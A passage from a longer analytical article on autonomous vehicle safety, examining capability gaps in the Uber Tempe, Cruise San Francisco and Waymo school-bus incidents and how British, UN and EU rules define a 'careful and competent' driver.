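Uber had restricted emergency braking because it was concerned that false alarms would cause unnecessary extreme manoeuvres. The software limited deceleration to 7 m/s² and its rate of increase to 5 m/s³. If avoiding a collision required exceeding either limit, the software delayed braking for one second, or until the operator took over, while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. It did not alert the operator when the delay began. If the car still could not avoid the collision within the limits after the delay, the software sounded an alert and slowed the car gradually. It was not designed to brake hard just to make the impact less severe.

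In Tempe, the wait began 1.2 seconds before impact and ended with 0.2 seconds left. The car hit the woman at 63 km/h.

A rough calculation shows the effect of each restriction. When the wait began, the car was about 22 metres from the point of impact. If it had braked immediately within the same limits, it would still have hit her at about 56 km/h, because the deceleration takes 1.4 seconds to build up to 7 m/s². With a build-up limit of 20 m/s³, which Uber adopted after the crash, the impact speed would have been about 37 km/h. To stop in time under the original limits, the car had to start braking about 42 metres away, a little over two seconds before impact. At that point, the software still predicted that she would travel along the next lane. Better emergency braking could have made the impact less severe, but to avoid it by braking alone, the software had to predict her path sooner.

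### The operator and the company

According to the NTSB, the probable cause of the crash was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the automated system. The operator was streaming a television show on a phone and looked down from about 6 seconds until about 1 second before impact. Investigators found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity.

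They also blamed an inadequate safety culture for several contributing factors. Uber's group had no safety division or dedicated safety manager. It rarely reviewed footage of its operators, and it had cut the number of operators per car from two to one the previous autumn. Fortune (2019) noted that other companies, including Cruise, used two. Uber also switched off the Volvo's collision warning and automatic emergency braking while Uber's own system was driving.

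These explanations are compatible with a missing capability. A car under development will lack some capabilities, and Uber relied on the operator to supply them. The test operation as a whole therefore needed a way to detect, in time to help, that the operator had stopped watching. After the crash, Uber added real-time monitoring of operators' attention and put a second person back in the car.

Uber also changed the software so that it could assign the goal of crossing the road to a pedestrian who was not at a crosswalk, kept an object's previous positions when it reclassified the object, and no longer waited before emergency braking. When Uber simulated the crash with software from September 2018, the system classified the woman correctly from 88 metres away and began braking more than 4 seconds before the original impact, which prevented the simulated crash. This is good evidence that the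 changes deal with this crash, but weaker evidence that the software would handle the next unusual road user, because the engineers already knew which case they had to solve.

### San Francisco, 2023: pulling over with a person beneath the car

On 2 October 2023, a hit-and-run driver struck a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw them into the next lane. A driverless Cruise taxi could not stop in time and also hit the pedestrian, then dragged them about 6 metres while pulling over (Autoblog, 2023).

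The hit-and-run collision put the pedestrian in the taxi's lane, but it doesn't explain why the taxi moved after hitting them. Before moving after a collision, a car has to determine what it hit, where that person or object is now, and whether moving could cause further harm. A human driver who is unsure about any of this can get out and look.

Cruise's software did have a "collision detection subsystem". Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) covers 950 units of driverless software containing it. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086*, the subsystem could cause a car to try to pull over when it should have remained stationary. NHTSA's own investigation quotes a passage from the recall saying this could happen when the car had hit a pedestrian who was "low on the ground" in front of it.

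The taxi responded to the collision as if it should clear the lane. That is often the right response, because a car stopped in a traffic lane can cause a second crash. But pulling over is safe only if nobody is under or against the car, just as stopping was safe for the protective vehicle only if it was not on a slip road. A fallback also needs capabilities of its own, which developers can easily overlook if they assume the difficult part is over when the fallback begins.

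It is unclear whether Cruise had never specified the capability to locate a person after a collision, or whether the car performed it badly. The recall report has "NR" in the field for the cause of the defect. The software distinguished between staying put and pulling over, so Cruise had specified the general capability to choose a response. If the specification required the car to establish that nobody was beneath it, the subsystem did not meet that requirement. If it only required the car to classify collisions by, say, their force and direction, Cruise had not specified the capability to locate a person. The reference to a pedestrian low on the ground would fit either explanation.

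Cruise developed a software update and installed it in its supervised test fleet, according to a company statement in Autonomous Vehicle International. The recall identifies which response was wrong, but a tester would also need to know how certain the car must be that nobody is underneath it before it moves.

If the car stayed stationary after any contact with a person until a human confirmed that it could move, it would need to recognise only that it had hit someone, not where the person had ended up. The human would still need a view of the space beneath the car, and the car might block a lane of fast traffic while it waited.

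Cruise described the recall as voluntary and the result of a new analysis. It also called its 26 October decision to pause driverless operation "proactive", but Autoblog reported that the pause followed action by California's regulators. NHTSA had also received two reports of crashes involving pedestrians and found two public reports of Cruise cars encroaching on pedestrians in crosswalks. The recall dealt only with what a car does after a collision, so it could not resolve concerns about how cautiously the cars approached people.

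### School buses: a named capability with a conflict beneath it

When an American school bus stops for children, it flashes red lights and extends a stop arm, a hinged sign on its side. In Texas, approaching drivers must stop and stay stopped while these signals are on. Thorn and colleagues had included school buses in their list for NHTSA, published in 2018, seven years before Waymo's cars began to attract attention for breaking this rule.

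The entry covers several lower-level capabilities. The car has to recognise the bus, see its signals from any direction, stop, stay stopped until the signals end, and give this priority over its other goals. Waymo's cars often managed the first few. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo describes a defect in which cars that had stopped or were stopping for a school bus set off again too early.

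Waymo had designed its cars to avoid holding up "priority vehicles", which included public buses and school buses. In August 2025, it released software with a new method of predicting what other road users intended to do. This software could classify a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus, and the car would then drive on to get out of the way.

The wrong prediction was a performance failure. But the software also let the aim of keeping out of a bus's way override the duty to remain stopped for it, which is better described as a gap in the specification. Waymo's remedy corrected the priority, so a car with the new software could wrongly determine that it was in the way and still remain stopped.

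Each capability might have passed a test separately. A tester could have checked that the car made way for a public bus and that it stopped for a school bus, without keeping the school bus there long enough for the two capabilities to conflict. A change to one capability had unintentionally disrupted another. According to Waymo, the features for priority vehicles had existed before August without causing this behaviour.

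The main events were as follows.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Mid-September 2025 | Waymo deploys the August software widely |
| 22 September | First known event: a car slows to 5 mph (8 km/h) for a bus, then proceeds too early |
| 17 October | NHTSA opens an investigation after a media report |
| 30 October | Waymo decides to issue a fix outside its normal release schedule |
| 5 to 17 November | Waymo installs the fix |
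| 10 December | Waymo files a recall covering 3,067 vehicles |
| 12 January 2026 | A Waymo car passes a school bus in Austin after consulting a remote assistant |
| 6 November 2026 | NHTSA opens a query into whether the recall was adequate, covering 2,895 vehicles |

### Other ways to pass a bus

The recall's explanation does not fit every case. The video that first drew attention to the problem shows a Waymo car in Atlanta driving around the front of a stopped school bus. *Feds ask Waymo about robotaxis repeatedly passing school buses in Austin* reports Waymo's explanation that the bus was partly blocking a driveway and that the car could not see the bus's lights or stop sign. If so, the car lacked the capability to allow for signals it could not see, for example by treating any stationary school bus as possibly loading until it had a clear view.

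NTSB's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), describes an incident on 12 January in which the car stopped for an oncoming school bus in Austin and sent a human remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out.

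The car had correctly stopped and asked for help when its software could not tell whether the signals were active. The human assistant, whom Waymo had made responsible for resolving that doubt, then gave the wrong answer. NTSB has not yet determined why, but possible reasons include a poor image, too little time or a misunderstanding of the question. Depending on the reason, the remedy might be a better camera view, a different procedure or more training. Waymo could also have the car stay stopped if its sensors still indicated that the signals might be active, even if the assistant said they were not.

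### Did the violations stop?

Waymo vehicles continued to pass school buses illegally after the company's software update. *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (Topka, 2025), an email sent to Waymo on NHTSA's behalf on 24 November 2025, states that the Austin school district had documented 19 incidents, at least five of which the district dated after the update. *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* (Ekbatani, 2026) reports that the total had reached 24 by mid-January 2026.

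According to the district's figures, at most 14 incidents happened in roughly the first three months of the school year, before the fix, and at least ten happened in the two months after it, which included the winter holiday. The rate in Austin had therefore not visibly fallen by January. This comparison is rough because it ignores how many miles Waymo's cars drove and how often they met a school bus.

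The number of violations in Atlanta is less clear. Education Week (2026) reported nine since May 2025, but a Reuters report in Claims Journal, *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), reported six.

NHTSA said in November 2026 that most of the incidents it had identified took place after Waymo finished installing the fix. The total is not public, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). The fix may still have had an effect, since the period after it was nearly a year, compared with only eight weeks between the first known event and the fix. NHTSA has not concluded its query.

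Waymo says it has made major improvements and has received no school bus citations since March 2026 (St-Pierre, 2026, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*). This is encouraging, but a violation leads to a citation only if someone records and pursues it, and schools are closed for much of the summer.

### How Waymo weighed the risk

Waymo said in its recall filing that no collisions had occurred and that its cars could still detect and avoid people while passing a bus. Its chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, said Waymo's cars had 12 times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

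A good overall record helps in judging whether the cars are acceptably safe, but it does not prove that they have every capability they need. Children step out from behind buses, where no sensor on the car can see them. In January 2026, a Waymo car struck a child who ran out from behind a double-parked SUV in Santa Monica. Waymo said its technology had detected the child "as soon as they began to emerge", according to Education Week. Prompt detection did not prevent that collision, and the law on school buses exists partly so that children do not have to depend on being detected in time.

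Human drivers break this law too. Of the six vehicles that passed the stopped bus in Austin on 12 January, only one was Waymo's. Waymo's Safety Board considered how often people pass stopped school buses before deciding on the recall. Comparing the company's cars with human drivers helps to judge the size of the risk, but the cars still needed the capability, and a software error can affect thousands of them on the same day.

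Waymo could also have temporarily avoided relying on the capability by not operating when children were travelling to and from school, as the Austin district had asked. It was still operating at those times on 12 January, when its car passed the bus at about 7:55 a.m. Restricting the ODD this way would have inconvenienced passengers but given the engineers time to find the remaining causes.

### What could the developers have known beforehand?

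After a crash, investigators can trace events back from the condition that mattered, which beforehand was only one of many. The team that studied the slow protective vehicle had to examine hundreds of combinations for a single operating mode. A gap that seems obvious in an accident report may have been an unremarkable entry in a list like that, so it is fairer to ask what evidence the developers had at the time.

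Uber had plenty of evidence that people cross roads away from crosswalks, so its developers could have seen before the crash that the car had to predict such crossings. Uber trained its operators on a closed course with motorised dummies, some of which represented jaywalking pedestrians. Operators told NTSB that they routinely met jaywalkers while the cars were driving themselves. At the crash site, the central reservation had brick paving that looked like a path, and four signs telling people not to cross.

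The exact sequence would have been much harder to foresee. It required a person with a bicycle, a classification that kept changing, and a rule that discarded her earlier positions each time it changed. But even without thinking of a bicycle, the developers could have asked what would happen to an object's predicted path when its class changed. Hindsight may make that question seem more obvious than it was in 2017.

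The NTSB had reported in 2019 that the impact in Tempe pushed the woman under the car, which carried her along, and that she came to rest 23 metres away. Cruise, like anyone else developing a driverless car after that, could have known that a person might end up beneath it. Developers might still not have foreseen that their own software would respond by pulling over, especially if one team worked on detecting collisions and another on moving the car out of traffic.

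Accident records also give a distorted picture of how well developers find gaps. If a team finds a missing capability during hazard analysis and adds it, there is no crash and usually no public document. These three incidents therefore cannot show how often the methods in use fail, or whether another method would have done better.

A company could test whether a gap was obvious only in hindsight by giving the specification from before the incident to engineers who have not heard about it. If most of them listed the gap among their main concerns, the original team could probably have found it. The gap was much less obvious than it later seemed if the engineers raised 300 concerns and few engineers mentioned it. The test would work better for an obscure incident than for Tempe, which most engineers in the field know about.

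Waymo has the strongest case that the original defect was hard to predict, because the features involved had worked together until another part of the software changed. Each later violation weakens that argument. By the time the remote assistant answered "No", NHTSA had been investigating for nearly three months, and Waymo had already tested its software on the district's buses.

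## Why laws and standards state capabilities in general terms: the "careful and competent" driver

A bystander can tell whether a car has broken the Texas law on school buses. Rules on automated driving are rarely so specific. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 bases its safety standard on "careful and competent" human drivers, and UN and EU rules use similar words. With this phrase, lawmakers don't have to list everything such a driver can do. Developers still need the list, because a machine starts with none of a person's capabilities.

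### Ten draft principles in Britain

Before authorising a vehicle to drive itself on British roads, the transport secretary must decide whether it can do so safely and legally. The Act requires the minister to have particular regard to a Statement of Safety Principles when judging safety. The UK Government's *Automated vehicles* set out a draft of the statement in June 2026. The consultation was due to close on 9 September, according to the law firm CMS's *UK Government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*, and no final version appears to have followed by early December.

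The Act allows the standard to be equivalent to, or higher than, that of careful and competent human drivers. The UK Government proposes equivalence, partly because nobody has defined a higher standard and partly because the UN rules use the same one. When an earlier government proposed this standard, 56% of respondents supported it and 39% opposed it. Some respondents wanted a more ambitious standard, and many asked what "careful and competent" meant.

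People in six public workshops also found the phrase somewhat ambiguous, but they could readily describe what a careful driver does, such as anticipating hazards and choosing a speed to suit the conditions. The government therefore based its ten principles on behaviour. These include obeying traffic law, controlling the vehicle, responding to hazards, adapting to the road and weather, and staying within design limits.

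A developer who worked only from the ten principles would miss some of what a driverless taxi must be able to do. Under the draft, other parts of the regulatory system deal with handing control back to a person and checking that passengers wear seat belts. At the local level, the London Assembly Transport Committee's *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026) includes accessibility and passenger safeguarding among its criteria for consenting to driverless services.

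It is also unclear how anyone would show that a fleet matches careful and competent drivers. The UK Government cites research by Waymo that found 85% fewer serious-injury crashes over 56.7 million miles, and concludes that the cars outperform the average driver. But that average includes people who drive drunk, tired or while looking at their phones. The consultation gives no crash rate for careful and competent drivers, so the 85% figure does not show how Waymo's cars compare with them.

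### One pedestrian, three sets of rules

All three rules cover how a vehicle should respond to pedestrians, so they can be compared on this behaviour. Under the British draft, vehicles should "predict, detect, and respond to hazards proactively" and interact safely with all road users, which includes "being considerate around pedestrians". Neither principle mentions people the car cannot yet see, although a careful driver would allow for them.

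In June 2026, the UN's vehicle standards forum adopted two sets of rules that UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) calls the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems. The rules also cover Level 3 systems, in which a person must sometimes take over, according to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026).

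One set is a global technical regulation, which each participating country decides whether and how to bring into its own law. The other is draft UN Regulation No. 185, for countries that recognise one another's vehicle approvals. The United Nations (2026) notified those countries of the draft on 30 July. Unless more than a fifth of them object within six months, it will count as adopted and could take effect at the end of January 2027.

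The law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) quotes the January draft of the global technical regulation, under which the ADS "shall detect and respond to objects and events" relevant to driving and its behaviour "shall not cause a collision". The draft sets no quantitative performance requirements and leaves open what counts as causing a collision. If a car at the speed limit hits a child who runs out from behind a van, one developer might blame the child's sudden movement and another the car's speed.

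The EU's rules on fully automated vehicles, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), combine general wording with figures. The general part requires "anticipatory behaviour" and explicitly applies it to pedestrians and cyclists who are obstructed, meaning hidden from view. An annex then sets figures for towns and rural roads:

- At up to 60 km/h, the vehicle must avoid hitting a pedestrian in plain view who crosses at no more than 5 km/h.
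- If the pedestrian was hidden, the vehicle must reduce its speed at impact by at least 20 km/h.

### What the figures settle

The first figure is specific enough to show that the car has to judge whether someone on the pavement is about to cross, which the clause does not mention. For another emergency, a vehicle cutting in, the regulation assumes that most automated vehicles can start braking after 0.1 seconds, reach full braking 0.3 seconds later and decelerate at 6 m/s². With those values, a car travelling at 60 km/h has to start braking about 27 metres away, or 1.6 seconds before it would reach the pedestrian. Someone walking at 5 km/h is then still about 2.3 metres from the point of impact. On a street with a lane 3 metres wide and no parking, that person may still be on the pavement.

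The second figure is harder to interpret. The table shows how far ahead of the car the hidden pedestrian must appear, based on the same braking values.

| Speed when the pedestrian appears | Highest impact speed allowed | Distance needed to slow by 20 km/h | Distance needed to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 km/h | 10 km/h | about 7 m | about 8 m |
| 40 km/h | 20 km/h | about 11 m | about 13 m |
| 50 km/h | 30 km/h | about 14 m | about 20 m |
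| 60 km/h | 40 km/h | about 17 m | about 27 m |

If testers make a dummy step out 14 metres ahead, a car can approach at 50 km/h, hit it at 30 km/h and still meet the figure. If the dummy steps out 10 metres ahead, the car can be travelling at no more than about 38 km/h, so it must have slowed down before it could see anyone. The distance therefore determines whether the test checks anticipation or only braking. The clause does not set a distance, and mentions Euro NCAP's test scenarios only as possible guidance.

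To gain approval, the manufacturer must meet the figure and also demonstrate anticipatory behaviour and the absence of unreasonable risk. The last two are again general requirements. Before the regulation was final, the European Transport Safety Council, a campaign group, objected that the draft's tests concentrated on other vehicles and that this was insufficient for urban use.

A developer working from the British draft has to decide much more. For a van parked at the kerb, the engineers must choose how large a hidden space has to be before the car treats it as a hazard, whether to assume it hides an adult or a running child, how much grip to assume, and what risk of a collision to accept. They can calculate a speed with the formula from Graubohm and colleagues only after making these choices.

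### Goals in guidance: "tolerated" by what measure?

Voluntary guidance leaves similar decisions to developers. The Safety-Critical Systems Club, a British professional network, publishes a set of assurance objectives called SCSC-153B. One objective is that "Operational inputs inconsistent with training inputs are tolerated." It addresses a weakness of machine learning models, which can behave unpredictably when they receive data unlike their training examples.

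Engineers applying the objective to a pedestrian detector first have to define "inconsistent". A person pulling a sledge may be unlike anything in the training images, but so may an ordinary pedestrian seen through a dirty lens. The engineers then have to choose how to detect such inputs. Suppose a monitor examines ten images a second and wrongly flags 1% of them as unfamiliar. It will raise 360 false alarms an hour, so the car cannot stop for every one. If the car waits for several flags in a row, it will respond later to a real problem.

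"Tolerated" also has several reasonable meanings. The car might slow down, rely on another sensor, ask a remote operator for help, or carry on if tests show that the detector still works. A system could meet the objective in any of these ways and still hit the child behind the van, because an image of a van with an empty gap beside it is consistent with the training data.

UL 4600, *Evaluation of Autonomous Products*, is an American standard first published in 2020. It requires developers to build a safety case and have it independently assessed, but it doesn't set pass marks for the vehicle's driving or prescribe a technology. Its long lists of prompts cover hazards, conditions and common mistakes that the safety case should address. The prompts range from mandatory to recommended, and developers can set some aside if they record why.

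The prompts in UL 4600 help a team find missing capabilities better than an objective alone would, because a team that reads a prompt about people in unusual clothing will at least discuss the subject. The York guidance instead gives developers steps to follow. Under either document, developers still choose the level of performance and have to persuade an assessor that it is enough.

### The case for general wording

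The most practical argument for general requirements is that they can fit many designs. A requirement for lidar to detect a pedestrian at 60 metres would not apply to a car that uses only cameras, nor would a requirement for the accuracy of a pedestrian detector apply to a monolithic learned system that has none. A requirement to "respond to hazards" applies to all of these designs. General requirements also suit countries with different legal systems. Sidley contrasts EU countries, where an authority approves a vehicle before sale, with the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles.

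General wording also stays current for longer. According to Sidley, the UN rules took about ten years to finish, so any sensor figures in the first drafts would probably have been out of date by the final one. The EU's more detailed regulation has already needed changes. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) added technical requirements for cars that park themselves, four years after the original.

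Detailed figures can also be wrong for some conditions. The EU limits for vehicles that cut in apply "independently of environmental conditions", although they assume a deceleration of 6 m/s². On ice, a car may decelerate at only 1 m/s², which is too little to meet the limits at normal driving speeds, however well the system is engineered. The developer would have to exclude ice from the ODD or use the clause that permits other values if the manufacturer documents and justifies them. A general duty to adapt to the road surface avoids this problem.

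The drawback of a numerical target for deaths or injuries is that nobody can check before approval whether a system meets it. The EU regulation gives an indicative limit of one death per 10 million hours of operation. To show with 95% confidence that a fleet met this limit, a company would need about 30 million hours without a death. A fleet of 1,500 vehicles, each driving 12 hours a day, would take more than four years to reach that total, and the company would have changed the software many times by then. The UK Government rejected a numerical target partly because early British fleets will be too small to produce statistically significant results.

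Supporters of general rules also worry that developers will design systems only to pass the test. A team given only the 20 km/h figure can meet it with faster brakes, without enabling the car to slow down before a hidden gap. A duty to anticipate hazards is harder to meet with faster brakes alone.

General duties can also cover what a detailed clause omits. After a crash, the EU regulation requires the ADS to aim to stop and perform a "minimal risk manoeuvre", which ends in the safest possible place "taking into account surrounding traffic and road infrastructure". A person under the car is neither traffic nor infrastructure, so an ADS designed only around these clauses might drag that person along the road, as Cruise's taxi did in San Francisco (where the EU rules did not apply). Doing so would violate the regulation's general requirement that the ADS give "the highest priority to the protection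 of human life".

Finally, general wording leaves responsibility with the company that knows the system best. If a regulator published a supposedly complete list of capabilities, a developer could defend leaving one out by pointing out that it wasn't on the list. The EU regulation explicitly keeps the manufacturer responsible for the safety of the ADS throughout its life, even after approval.

### The case against it

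The same freedom makes systems difficult to compare. Suppose one company takes "proactively" to mean that its car brakes as soon as it sees part of a pedestrian, while another has its car slow down before every gap it can't see into. Both can write in their safety cases that the car responds proactively to hazards. An assessor couldn't distinguish the cars from these claims alone, and to test them would have to choose a pass mark, because the law doesn't set one and the companies haven't agreed on one.

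Proposed guidance on the UN rules would not remove the difference. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, a summary of one proposal, manufacturers should explain how they determine and apply the concept of a competent and careful driver. They may compare the ADS with a reference driver, assess its behaviour, or both, and the guidance would not treat any approach as better. This is reasonable while nobody knows which approach works best, but two companies could present evidence with almost nothing in common.

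Approval authorities may also interpret the rules differently. Countries that apply the UN regulation generally recognise one another's approvals, so a developer has a reason to apply to the authority with the most lenient interpretation. Britain would have some protection from this because it plans its own authorisation process on top of the international approval.

A definition can allow a weak interpretation. The EU's 2026 rules for automated parking require tests with the "smallest relevant object", which the manufacturer specifies and the rules define as the smallest vulnerable road user that the feature "is able to detect and react to". Under a literal reading, if a car cannot detect anyone shorter than 1.2 metres, its smallest relevant object is 1.2 metres tall, and a test with that object would not reveal that the car misses toddlers. The rules also require the car to avoid all collisions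 with road users, and they let the approval authority set the pass criteria and demand more tests. The authority would therefore have good grounds to reject such a car, but if it overlooked the problem, it might approve the car because it stopped for the manufacturer's chosen test dummy.

Some legal systems cannot easily use general wording. Sidley points out that American law requires federal vehicle safety standards to be specific and objective. The firm considers it almost certain that the United States will not copy the UN text into its regulations. GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) reports that China, which also took part in the UN work, told a meeting in January 2026 that its own regulation builds on the draft with "additional and more detailed provisions". This suggests that a general text can be useful as a shared base to which each country adds detail.

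Much of the argument for general wording concerns thresholds and technologies, where it is convincing. It is a weaker reason to leave a capability unnamed. The EU regulation uses the word "obstructed" in its general part to cover hidden pedestrians, so every developer has to consider them, but it does not dictate a sensor, a speed or a design. The British principles could do the same without becoming outdated any sooner.

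### Making developers state their competencies

Rules can stay general and still give assessors something to check if each developer must write down the specifics for its own system. The engineering consultancy HORIBA MIRA (2023) proposed this in a safety and security framework for low-speed automated vehicles. The definition of a system would have to include its behavioural competencies and a "Minimum Equipment List", a term familiar from aviation, of the subsystems that must be free of faults for the vehicle to operate in a given mode.

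A vehicle could have several combinations of operating conditions, competencies and equipment. For example, a shuttle with all its sensors working might be allowed to turn across oncoming traffic at 25 km/h. If a long-range sensor failed, it might switch to a mode that limits it to 10 km/h and rules out such turns. An assessor could check that the working sensors were good enough for the competencies that remained. Defining these combinations links what the vehicle does to the parts it needs, much as a capability graph does, and makes the developer plan for degraded operation before anything fails.

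HORIBA MIRA also analysed the hazards of road transport in general and wrote safety goals for them, which developers can use as a starting point. But if a developer lists "responds to pedestrians" as a competency, somebody still has to ask whether that includes pedestrians hidden behind parked vans. The main benefit of writing the competencies down is that an assessor can look for such omissions by comparing the list with other developers' definitions and with published lists.

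The UN guidance may give assessors a similar prompt. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) summarises a European Commission proposal to judge how well a manufacturer's tests cover the ODD by considering the operating environment, competencies, types of scenario and traffic rules together. A footnote rightly states that no single item is enough. A company might test every competency on its list without testing any of them in fog. The assessor would still have to decide how much coverage is sufficient. The UN forum expected to adopt the guidance formally in November 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *GRVA workshops on ADS status report*.

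### Defining the driver

*Being Good (at Driving)* (2025), by Fraade-Blanar, Favarò and colleagues, most of them at Waymo, proposes defining the human standard more precisely through a concept called "drivership". It bases good driving on what road users expect of one another, and distinguishes three kinds of expectation. Empirical expectations are what people believe others will do, normative expectations are what people believe others should do, and "furtherance" expectations concern behaviour that could improve road transport over time. Drivership is mainly about normative expectations, within the limits of what is physically and technically possible.

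The distinction applies to the parked van. On a given street, residents may expect most drivers to pass it at 45 km/h, but may also believe that drivers should slow down because a child could run out. A developer who copied typical driving would meet only the first expectation. One who placed sensors at the front corners of the car, to see past the van sooner than a person could, might meet an expectation that people do not yet have of human drivers. Data on ordinary traffic therefore cannot by itself define a careful driver.

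However, it does not supply the speed. People disagree about how drivers should behave, and a cyclist, a parent and a bus passenger running late may want different things from the same car. Somebody has to decide whose expectations count. Public bodies should make this decision along with Waymo, because a developer has an interest in the standard by which it will be judged.

Some models that turn the careful driver into a calculation assume that the driver does nothing until danger appears and then brakes as hard as possible. This gives a clear limit for judging whether a collision was avoidable, but it leaves out defensive driving, so a car could match the model exactly and still approach every hidden gap too fast.

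Driving examiners' standards offer a more familiar benchmark. The UK Government reports that the agency that runs Britain's driving tests has worked with the country's vehicle approval authority to adapt the examiners' assessment framework into a set of competencies for automated vehicles. They intend to use it first for commercial pilot schemes. For automated lane keeping, the Dutch vehicle authority is considering a demanding definition of a careful and competent driver as one good enough to enter the training programme for driving examiners.

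Both approaches use people with long experience of judging whether driving is safe, and both produce something an assessor can observe. But driving tests were designed for people, about whom an examiner can assume a great deal. If a learner stops for a child at a crossing, the examiner does not need to check that the learner would also recognise a child in a dinosaur costume.
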